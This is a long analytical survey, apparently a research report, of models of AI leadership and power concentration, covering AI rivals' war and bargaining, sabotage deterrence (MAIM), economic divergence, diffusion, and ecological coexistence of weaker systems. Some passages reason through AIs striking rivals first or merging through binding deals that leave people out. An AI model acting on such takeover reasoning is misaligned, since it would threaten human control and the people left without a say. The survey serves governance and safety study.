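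In one of the draft's examples, the leader is at least 92% sure of defeating a single rival. If it faced ten rivals and its chances against each were independent, its chance of defeating them all could be as low as 43%. A very capable leader might defeat all ten with the same method, and then the extra rivals would add little protection. But an AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader has another reason to hold back, because a stronger rival could destroy it while it prepared its attack.

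### Agreements among AIs

Fighting wastes resources that both sides could have kept. Suppose a war between two AIs would leave the stronger with 48% of the original resources and the weaker with 32%, and destroy the remaining 20%. If they make a deal instead and split that 20% equally, they get 58% and 42%. The weaker AI keeps a large share because it could have done a lot of damage.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless assume that powerful AIs would fight. They follow the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that rational parties may go to war if they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or if they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. A growing leader creates the second problem because it can accept the follower's concessions, become stronger from them, and still attack. This argument for war is much weaker if AIs can inspect each other's code or jointly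 build a system that enforces the deal.

If AIs can make binding agreements, several of them could become one agent. For example, two AIs with goals *U*₁ and *U*₂ might build a successor that maximises

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂.

Under standard assumptions, every efficient compromise (one where neither side could do better without the other doing worse) has this form. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ depend on what each AI could have achieved without a deal. The successor's aims would partly be those of a system that never led, even though from outside it might look like a leader that had won. People would have a say only if one of the parties represented them or they could threaten to disrupt the agreement.

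### Coalitions that shed members

A majority that takes over might not stay together. Tom Davidson considers this problem in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which argues that a trading bloc with over half of world output might leave everyone else far behind if growth keeps accelerating. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, a bloc of 51 could outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could outgrow the remaining 25, and so on through groups of 14, 8, 5 and 3, until two people were left. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

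Davidson gives four reasons why the bloc's members might go ahead despite the risk that it later splits. They might accept that risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology, such as democracy, might hold the bloc together. Members might use AI to make binding commitments not to split. Or the bloc might be a single country whose government can stop one half of its economy from breaking away. He finds ideology and government power especially convincing. The latter does seem a strong reply for a country, but it leaves open who controls the government.

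Foresight could also stop the splitting partway. Suppose people join a bloc only if they are sure of keeping their place. A bloc of two is safe because neither member has a majority, but a bloc of three is unsafe because two members could drop the third. A bloc of four is safe because the other three would have to form a bloc to drop one member, and nobody would trust a bloc of that size. The same reasoning makes 8, 16, 32 and 64 safe and every size in between unsafe. Out of 100 people, 64 could therefore outgrow the other 36 and then stay together. The exact number depends on assuming equal shares and very cautious members, but the example shows that fear of a later split needn't protect the people left out at the start.

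Repeated dealings can also hold a group together. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) models how promises of future rewards and threats of punishment can keep members from breaking away. This only works while the remaining members can still reward or punish those who leave, so it would not deter a faction that had completely outgrown them.

### Followers who can block the leader

A follower that can't match the leader might still be able to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each state expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, so none tries. Rivals might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort.

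The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would strike back. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them: a clear line that triggers a response, a visible attack, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, which include whether a strike would succeed. A state could rebuild a destroyed data centre, spread training across many sites or move it underground.

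Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM is a form of pre-emption, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. They suggest fully automated AI research as a line that states could watch for. They expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat for a state to easily put them underground to protect them from strikes.

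The reply about retaliation is sound, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal implies. Improvements in research software might also be much harder to see than a new building. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if better security made covert sabotage impossible, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable.

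Another criticism, which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would also have to pay for defences, and that its persistence would justify harsher measures. This is reasonable, but it means that sabotage works mainly by stopping projects and much less by discouraging them.

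Nuclear deterrence works differently, as a model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the cost of the war that follows if it fails, and *I* the cost of launching it. The strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success is greater than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

With *I* = 1, *D* = 100 and π = 0.9, this threshold is about 12. If *D* rises to 1,000, the threshold rises to 112, so a worse war makes a first strike less attractive. In the paper's model of an AI race, *D* drops out because the rival will go ahead anyway, so waiting doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. Even the prospect of extinction therefore doesn't deter either side.

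*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause, and finds cost levels at which pausing is in a state's own interest. The disagreement largely depends on whether one state's restraint lowers the total risk. It does if the other state would also pause, or if the pausing state can stop the other. A credible ability to sabotage the other state would therefore change the race model's central assumption.

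In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three steps, assuming the United States leads and China is behind. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If it does expect that, he gives a 60% chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's estimates, but even a 25% chance seriously weakens the view that only the leader matters. Delaney adds that Russia might have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it can't compete in AI. A country's power to block the leader may therefore depend more on its missiles and hackers than on its AI.

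A weaker party that can block a leader's plans may not be able to steer the outcome, and blocking could end in disaster. China might fear American retaliation, and the United States might mistake a real threat for a bluff. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in 2026, warns that a race would make a Taiwan Strait crisis more likely to turn into war. Researchers at RAND have proposed less aggressive ways to preserve a balance. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons without trying to win the race or slow it down. These approaches could also protect a follower, but only if defence can keep up with a more capable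 attacker.

The proposals also conflict with part of the polarity model. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to be able to see each other's projects, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that uncertainty about who is ahead makes attacks less likely. They disagree because they make different assumptions about bargaining. Visibility helps states that can make and keep agreements, but among AIs that can't, it mainly lets the leader learn that it is safe to attack.

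### Attack, defence and one harmful system

A large majority of safe systems may not be enough to contain one harmful system, depending on how much effort defence takes compared with attack. That balance can change as both sides put in more effort. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe an attacker and a defender who both search for flaws in the defender's software. An attack succeeds if the attacker finds a flaw that the defender has missed. At low effort, they will probably find different flaws, which favours the attacker. At very high effort, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, leaving few for the attacker to exploit.

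Suppose the software has 100 flaws and each side has the same independent chance of finding any one of them.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Expected flaws only the attacker finds | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better AI on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A weaker attacker does worse, but only against a thorough defender. If the attacker finds 10% of the flaws and the defender finds 99%, the attack has about a 10% chance of success. If the defender finds only half, the chance is over 99%. A well-resourced majority could then contain a weak harmful system by fixing almost all software flaws, including those in the systems of people who can't afford to fix them.

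This may not carry over to biology, since nobody can patch the human body as quickly as a program. The risk also grows with the number of harmful systems. If each of 20 systems has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Defenders would then have to make each attack much less likely to succeed or prevent most of those systems from operating.

The balance between attack and defence also affects the leader. Quick attack and slow defence favour a unipolar outcome, as in the polarity model, but they also mean that any weaker system able to attack is a threat to a leader that holds back. Even a cautious leader then has a reason to strike first. If defence is easier, followers can survive without matching the leader's ability, and the leader risks less by leaving them alone.

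## Economic models of whether a lead grows or shrinks

Game-theoretic models can show how much influence a share of the world's resources gives its holder, but most of them assume that the shares are fixed. Once AI does much of the work in an economy, the shares could change quickly. The leading country might grow so much faster than the others that it ends up with nearly everything, or the others might copy its technology and catch up. Economic models can help identify the conditions under which each outcome would occur.

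### Growth that rises with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep the same relative sizes. Davidson's essay for Forethought considers what would happen if growth sped up over time instead. At present, a country can't simply spend its extra output on more workers. If AI and robots could do all human work, it could, and the additional labour would produce more output to spend on labour. (Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.)

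He illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is the time in years and *k* sets how strongly growth responds to size. At any moment, a country's growth rate is *k* times its output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and the two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. The larger one grows at 2% a year at first, and the smaller one at 1%.

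| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The follower's economy grows along the same curve as the leader's, 50 years behind. Because that growth is hyperbolic, the leader's fixed head start becomes more and more valuable, just as a fixed lead of months would.

The leader's output would become infinite in year 50, which can't happen, but the argument doesn't depend on growth going that far. In Davidson's more modest case, one country has 50% more output than another and both grow at 3% a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, so the leader has 128 times the follower's output. He thinks doubling times of a few weeks may be possible at the limits of technology.

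### Trade and essential suppliers

The equation treats each country as a closed economy. If countries trade freely, it applies to the trading bloc as a whole, and the largest bloc grows fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded together, their bloc would produce the other three quarters and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world.

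Davidson sees two ways for the United States to secure a majority of world output, either alone or with allies. A lead in AI might raise American output eightfold relative to the rest of the world, which would bring it to about 72% of the total. He takes the factor of eight from Britain's rising share of world output between 1500 and 1900, so it rests on one case. Alternatively, the United States could form a bloc with its allies. By his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. The bloc would lose its majority if even Australia, which produces about 1.5%, stayed out.

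No country makes everything it needs. For example, the most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its majority of world output, and growth would soon make up the loss. Recovery would take about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more plausible.

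This reply works if everyone's output falls by the same proportion. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output shrinks by two-thirds, while the others, who depend on it less, shrink only by half. The two sides would then be equal, and the leader would no longer be on course to outgrow anyone. So the leader's position depends on who controls the inputs that are hardest to replace, as well as on its total output.

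### Whether copying would keep pace

Davidson finds a different objection more convincing: followers can copy what the leader has to discover. Copying may be especially easy in AI. When OpenAI announced its model o1, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used to answer a question, and Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. A country also can't realistically stop others from buying a robot or a chip and taking it apart.

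The leader's own companies would spread its technology too. AI would supply abundant mental work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. An American AI company could earn a lot by helping a German manufacturer design better robots and build them with its existing machines. The sale makes both companies richer, but other German companies also learn something about how to make the robots. American output rises even as the country's share of future world output falls. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to ban many profitable sales.

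Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop diffusion. He can imagine a small group making that effort after seizing power in a coup. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on AI chips. In either case, the outcome would depend on political choices as well as on who had the best AI.

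In a public exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo extended his point about leaks and spying to copying products, which people also do at human speed. If the leader progressed 100 times as fast as normal, he argued, its rivals would finish copying each product long after it had become obsolete. Davidson answered that if AI speeds up invention 100-fold, rivals with their own AI should be able to speed up copying at least as much, because a copier starts with more clues than an inventor.

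Suppose that people without AI need two years to copy a technology, and that the leader progresses at 100 times the normal pace.

| Speed at which the follower copies | Time to copy | Leader's progress meanwhile, in normal years |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 2 years | 200 |
| 10 times human speed | 10 weeks | 20 |
| 100 times human speed | 1 week | 2 |

Kokotajlo accepted that diffusion might keep pace if Germany, France and Brazil all had AI as good as the leader's. He was thinking instead of an extremely fast takeoff in which rivals are six months behind the leader. That gap might separate AI that speeds up research 100-fold from AI that barely speeds it up. Davidson agreed that copying could plausibly be too slow in that case. But he expected AI software to plateau eventually, after which followers would have roughly equal AI and might still have years to catch up in factories and robots.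 Kokotajlo expected the leader to use its months of superiority to hold followers back.

Diffusion works poorly as a safeguard against a runaway lead when followers' AI is far behind the leader's. It works well when their AI is nearly as good, but then the lead is small anyway. Diffusion could still help followers with much worse AI if the leader's companies sold them access to better systems.

The historical evidence also suggests that technology spreads unevenly. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) follows countries over 1,097 five-year periods and estimates how long they take to leave the bottom group on several measures. The average is 16 years for capital per worker, 32 for human capital (chiefly schooling) and 44 for productivity (how much a country produces from given inputs). These figures show that countries acquire machines much sooner than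 they learn to use them well. Countries with below-median human capital take an average of 79 years to leave the least productive group, compared with 28 for the others, though Imam and Temple stress that this doesn't prove schooling causes the difference.

They conclude that access to AI is not the same as the capacity to benefit from it. Parello and Venturini (2025), in *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth*, model a similar condition, in which a follower's adoption of technology depends on its capital relative to the leader's. Diffusion may therefore help a rich follower with its own chip factories and engineers keep up long before it does much for a poor country. AI could weaken this pattern if it helped people repair machines, run factories and reorganise companies where those skills are scarce, but making existing experts more productive would mostly help countries that already have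 them.

### Claiming the resources of space

A leader that reached 90% of world output could still lose its lead, because technology presumably has limits. Once the leader reached them, it would stop growing and others could catch up. Davidson argues that it could keep its lead by claiming new resources while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would stay dominant even after everyone had the same technology.

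If a leader with 90% of world output claimed only the same share of the solar system's energy, its temporary lead in technology would become a lasting lead in resources. Davidson also considers whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 90% of those resources. It might if the first to arrive could take nearly everything, but others would have strong reasons to resist, and he leaves the question open.

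This argument supports the third condition of the leader-only view, that control lasts. Unlike the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, it requires only that an institution's claims to territory hold, not that the institution preserve its values for millions of years. But it also shows why a small share may still be worth having. A follower with 10% of the sun's energy would have more than 100 million times what now reaches Earth. Its people could be extremely rich, as long as the leader respected their claim.

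### Whether one company could outgrow everyone

Davidson thinks it unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI, and would then have to build more physical capital than everyone else owns before a rival caught up. Forethought puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. If the company began with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion.

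Davidson himself estimated that soon after AI could do all human work, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that the right starting point was the end of the rapid software improvement, when AI would be far more capable and might design faster-growing machines. That made the scenario more plausible to him, but he told Kokotajlo he would still bet against it.

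Companies that never lead in AI could still slow the leader. Davidson pointed out that ASML might refuse to help unless it received a large part of the profits, since it could wait six months and deal with the second AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought that a company with superintelligence could steal ASML's data, buy ASML or win over its suppliers. Davidson replied that much of the important knowledge is on isolated computers or in people's heads, and that replacing ASML would take the leader many months. Suppliers therefore have bargaining power, but only while another buyer is close behind the leader. If the leader could delay its rivals for years, as Davidson acknowledged, ASML would lose the option of waiting.

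### How several small gaps can feed one another

Davidson's equation describes each country with a single number. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), written for RAND, instead divides the lead into parts that can reinforce one another. A decisive economic advantage exists when economic feedback keeps widening the gap between leader and follower, so that the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes an imbalance of resources, whether or not the leader can or will use it to control anyone.

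The model has two economic blocs and four gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, and the deployment gap is the difference in how much work AI does across their economies. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and energy needed to run AI, and the capital gap covers other machines and buildings. Better technology encourages deployment, which produces data and experience that improve the technology. Better technology and wider deployment both raise income, which pays for hardware and other capital that allow further deployment.

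Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so zero means equality and 4.6 means a hundredfold difference. Write *x* for the technology gap and *z* for the deployment gap. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, and as long as there is enough hardware, they change at these rates:

d*x*/d*t* = λ₁*x* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

If λ₁ is negative, the technology gap tends to close by itself because the follower learns and copies. If λ₁ is positive, technology is self-reinforcing, meaning that the leader's better AI helps it improve faster than the follower can copy. λ₂ does the same job for deployment. β is the strength of learning from deployment, and ρ is how strongly better technology encourages deployment. The blocs return to equality only if

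λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

For a lead to shrink, the gaps must on balance tend to close by themselves, and that tendency must be stronger than the feedback loop between technology and deployment.

For example, if λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, each gap on its own halves about every 3.5 years. With β and ρ at 0.1, the combined lead still shrinks, by about 10% a year. With β and ρ at 0.3, it grows by about 10% a year, even though the follower copies as quickly as before. A lead can therefore keep growing without recursive self-improvement.

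Scarce hardware weakens this loop, because the leader can't learn from systems it has no chips to run. But a richer leader can spend more on chips and power stations than the follower. Sytsma finds that if this spending is large enough, and the leader learns enough from the extra deployment, a shortage that at first slowed the leader becomes a barrier to the follower. Slow investment in other capital gives the follower more time, but if hardware is plentiful, it doesn't change whether the gap eventually grows.

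### The simulations and their assumptions

Most of these parameters are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and other capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the blocs converged and the percentage in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's by year 20.

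| Head start | Converged, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Converged, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 | 45.8 | 23.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 52.8 | 22.2 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 56.6 | 20.0 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 62.0 | 20.2 | 58.4 |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more common but has almost no effect on whether the blocs converge. In the remaining runs, the gap grows without reaching a hundredfold, and the leader's income after 20 years averages only about 1.3 times the follower's. This technically counts as a decisive economic advantage, but the lead would look ordinary for decades.

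Technology was self-reinforcing in 96% of the hundredfold cases. Nearly all the others came from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and only two runs resulted from the loop between technology and deployment alone. A leader in the model can therefore dominate without recursive self-improvement, but this rarely produces an extreme gap within 20 years.

The table's figures of 39% to 62% for extreme dominance depend on the range chosen for λ₁, so they are not estimates of how likely it is. The simulations draw λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in about 62.5% of runs. A positive λ₁ always makes the model diverge, because no other parameter in the chosen ranges can offset it. More than half of the remaining runs converged.

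Roughly 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who thought there was only a 10% chance of self-reinforcing technology would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, instead of the 51% found across all the runs. That estimate still depends on the ranges assumed for the other parameters, including ranges of 0 to 1 for β and ρ that Sytsma says have no empirical precedent.

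The upper limit for λ₁ also depends on a guess about diffusion. Sytsma starts from an estimate that recent software progress is equivalent to a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and supposes that automated research makes it four times as fast. If half of this progress matters for the technology gap, and a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can, λ₁ is

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

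which he rounds down to 0.5. If only a tenth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the limit would be 0.21.

This calculation assumes that only the leader has automated its research. Because λ₁ stays constant for all 20 years of a simulation, a high value in effect means that the follower never automates its own research well enough to change the trend. That seems a strong assumption when companies and countries a few months behind are also trying to automate research. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap would become very large but would not grow forever.

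Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. Strong denial, which restricts the leader's advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure construction, averted a hundredfold gap by year 20 in 11.5% of cases with self-reinforcing technology and 92.8% of cases without it. Even the strongest limits on the leader's access to foreign markets averted the gap in only 0.8% and 19.3% of these cases, respectively. Acting earlier helped, but strong denial still averted the gap in only about a quarter of cases with self-reinforcing technology.

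The 92.8% figure offers limited reassurance because it comes from only about 80 runs, and the leader may still be dozens of times richer at the end. The model also represents denial as a change in its parameters and includes no mechanism by which a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose it. A follower that controlled an essential part of the chip supply chain might be able to, but most followers couldn't.

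The model has only two blocs, so it can't represent several followers forming an alliance or one of them changing sides. It also leaves out misalignment and loss of control, so the leader's AI always does what its operators intend. The results therefore apply to whether a country could pull ahead economically, but not to whether an AI could escape its makers and take over.

### What it costs to adopt late

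A country with no prospect of leading may care more about how long it waits for the leader's technology. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how much the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China would lose from that wait. It forecasts that AI will increase growth first in rich countries and later in poor ones.

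One reason is that machines save less money where wages are low. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000 a year in Seattle, but not one who costs $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and have less reliable electricity, and fewer of their managers have reorganised a company around new machines.

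In the model, machines do a fraction *f* of all tasks and people do the rest. With capital *K* and labour *L*, output is

*Y* = (*K*/*f*)^*f* × (*L*/(1 − *f*))^(1−*f*).

Each task is necessary, so human labor limits growth as long as some tasks require it. As *f* approaches 1, machines can produce more machines without that limit. In the central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years. Poorer countries get the same increase ten years later.

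The cost of the delay follows from a short formula. Let *B* be the full increase in the growth rate and *D* the delay in years. Once both groups have received the full boost, the delay has reduced poorer countries' incomes by a factor of

*e*^(*BD*).

When *B* is 0.16 and *D* is 10, this factor is 4.95, so incomes in year 25 are about a fifth of what they would have been without the delay. Coefficient Giving estimates the total loss over those 25 years at about $1.2 quadrillion in present value, roughly 11 times the world's current annual output.

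The precise figure depends heavily on the inputs. A 5-year delay gives a factor of 2.2, and a 20-year delay gives about 25. If AI eventually automates only half of the tasks people do now, growth in the leading economies peaks at 7.7% and the factor for a 10-year delay falls to 1.8. In the technical note to the model, *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) explains that the 18% comes from another published scenario of full automation and is not an empirical estimate.

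The ten-year delay has somewhat better support. The note cites historical estimates that slow-adopting countries got the internet and personal computers about six years after fast-adopting ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. It adds a few years because countries outside the West have used new technologies less intensively once they arrived. It also gives a cross-check. If the cost of machines relative to labour is ten times worse in poor countries, and machine costs halve every three years, the disadvantage takes

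3 × log₂(10) ≈ 10 years

to overcome. Both the factor of ten and the three years are illustrative, so this is only a rough check.

On the model's central settings, average income in these countries still rises about fivefold in 25 years, from $4,200 to roughly $22,000, but it would have reached about $108,000 without the delay. Latham-Proença leaves open what happens afterwards. The gap could persist if growth stayed high everywhere, close if the boost faded, or keep widening if growth continued to accelerate. The model leaves out trade, migration, capital flows and ownership of AI, any of which could change the result.

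### Those who never lead

The fivefold rise shows how a follower can lose nearly all its share of output and still become much richer. If the leader's output grew 1,000-fold and a follower's grew tenfold, the follower's share would almost disappear while its people became ten times better off. Economic models can show when this is possible, but not whether the leader would leave the follower alone. A large economic lead also wouldn't overcome nuclear deterrence by itself, since the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's.

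Living in the leading country would not guarantee a share of its gains either. If AI can replace human labour completely, as Sytsma assumes, people have an income only if they own capital or AI systems or receive money from those who do. The model measures each bloc's total income, so it doesn't show whether everyone in a country benefits or a few owners receive nearly everything.

AI companies that never lead could affect how the gains are divided. In Davidson's example of the German manufacturer, a single American company with the only advanced AI could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the profit. If several companies had similar AI, they would compete for the manufacturer's business, and the manufacturer might keep most of the profit. The German government could also tax the production on its territory. Competition from a second-best AI company might therefore shift a lot of income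 to people in other countries even if that company never overtook the leader, as long as it didn't collude with the leader and its government allowed it to export.

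## Ecological models of niches and populations

A second-best AI company can help its customers only while it stays in business. Since the 1920s, ecologists have studied the similar problem of when a weaker population can survive alongside a stronger one that uses some of the same resources. Their models show how weaker AI companies could survive even if nobody protects them and they never catch up.

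### When a weaker competitor survives

According to the principle of competitive exclusion, when two species depend on the same limited resource, the better competitor eventually displaces the other. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024) gives a more general version, in which the number of species that can stably coexist is at most the number of resources they compete for.

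A species that wins a competition for resources may be weaker in other respects. Suppose species A needs at least 5 units of food per hectare to maintain its numbers, and species B needs only 3. B keeps multiplying until the food falls to 3 units, and A starves, even if A grows much faster when food is plentiful. The most capable AI system could likewise lose to a cheaper one if customers only wanted a task done adequately at the lowest price.

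Most real competitors overlap only partly in what they use. The standard model of this case is the Lotka–Volterra model, which has one equation for each population:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − (*N*₁ + *a*₁₂*N*₂)/*K*₁)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − (*N*₂ + *a*₂₁*N*₁)/*K*₂)

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the populations, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are their growth rates when resources are plentiful. *K*₁ and *K*₂ are their capacities, the numbers the environment could support if each population were alone. The coefficient *a*₂₁ is the effect of one member of population 1 on population 2, and *a*₁₂ is the reverse. LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation* explains that a coefficient of 2 means each competitor hinders a population as much as two of its own members would, and a coefficient of ½ means two competitors hinder it as much as one of its own members would.

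The two populations coexist if each can grow from very low numbers while the other is at its capacity. This requires

*a*₁₂*K*₂ < *K*₁ and *a*₂₁*K*₁ < *K*₂.

A leader with a capacity of 100 can coexist with a follower with a capacity of 50. If the follower's effect on the leader is 0.5 and the leader's effect on the follower is 0.3, the leader settles at about 88 and the follower at about 24. If the leader's effect on the follower rises to 0.6, the follower dies out, because 100 leaders use as much of the resources followers need as 60 followers would, and the environment supports only 50 followers.

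The follower can also die out if the leader simply becomes more numerous. With the original effects of 0.5 and 0.3, and the follower's capacity still at 50, the results are:

| Leader's capacity | Leader settles at | Follower settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 24 |
| 150 | 147 | 6 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 |

Nothing about the follower has changed between these rows, and each member of the leading population affects it no more than before.

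Cui and colleagues express the condition in terms of niche overlap, which is 0 if two species use completely different resources and 1 if their needs are identical. In the simplest case, where the species affect each other equally, they coexist if the ratio of the larger capacity to the smaller is less than 1 divided by the overlap.

| Niche overlap | Largest capacity ratio that allows coexistence |
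|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 |

When the leader is far ahead, followers can therefore survive only if they need almost none of the resources it uses. Income isn't the same as capacity, but if it were a fair proxy, followers could survive a hundredfold economic gap of the kind in Sytsma's simulations only if their overlap with the leader were below 1%.

*Interacting populations 1* (Best, 2023) describes another possible outcome, in which each population can exclude the other and the starting numbers determine which one survives. For example, if the follower's effect on the leader were 3 and the leader's effect on the follower were 0.6, a follower population already at its capacity of 50 would keep out a small number of newcomers from the leader population, even though the leader is stronger. An early but inferior AI system might keep its position in the same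 way if customers had built their operations around it.

These results depend on the form of the equations. *Multi-species coexistence in Lotka-Volterra competitive systems with crowding effects* adds an extra penalty for very dense populations and finds that two or more competitors can then always coexist, because the strongest can't fill all the available space. Whether an AI leader would face such a penalty is unclear. Governments might restrict a dominant company, and electricity grids might limit how many copies can run in one region, but copies of a program don't spread diseases to one another as crowded animals do. (They could share a software flaw, which might have a similar effect.)

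Best's example is the replacement of red squirrels by grey squirrels in Britain. Competition for food explains only part of this, and a virus called squirrelpox has also played a significant role. An AI leader could similarly harm its followers in ways unrelated to competition for resources, and it could do so deliberately. In the example where the populations settle at 88 and 24, suppose the follower can grow by 50% a year when resources are plentiful. Competition from the leader reduces this to 20% when the follower is rare. If the leader also destroyed more than 20% of followers a year, they would die out despite having enough resources to survive.

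### What capacity and overlap could mean for AI

For an AI system, capacity might be the number of copies that would run if it had no competitors. That number depends on the available chips and electricity and on demand for the system's work. Overlap is the extent to which running more copies of one system leaves less chip capacity, electricity or demand for another.

A small model that sorts email on a phone uses the phone's own chip and battery, so it hardly competes with a leading model for hardware. But it competes for the customer, because the phone could instead send the emails to the leading model in a data centre. Its niche depends on the cost and delay of doing that and on whether the customer minds sharing the emails. The niche would shrink if the leading model became nearly free, even if the small model still worked as well as before.

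The overlap between AI systems and people depends mainly on the resources they both need, and little on whether they can do the same jobs. People need food, water, land and energy, while AI systems need electricity, chips, cooling and space for the machines. Data centres occupy very little land today, so the overlap in physical resources is probably small. It could become large if AI-run industry covered farmland with solar panels or bought up the energy used to make fertiliser. The equations also leave out property law, which protects people's access to these resources.

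According to Cui and colleagues, two species that share two resources can coexist stably only if each uses up relatively more of the resource that limits its own growth. An AI population limited mainly by advanced chips might meet this condition, because it would run short of chips before it left people short of land. If chips became plentiful and energy limited both AI and people, that protection would disappear.

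### Comparative advantage and a living wage

Comparative advantage gives economists another reason to expect that weaker parties would keep a role. Someone who is worse at everything can still gain from trade by specialising in what they are least bad at. Suppose an AI copy can draft 100 contracts or design 10 gardens in one hour, while a person can draft one contract or design one garden. The AI gives up 10 contracts for each garden it designs, while the person gives up only one. If the number of AI copies is fixed, both sides gain when the person designs gardens and trades each one for between 1 and 10 contracts.

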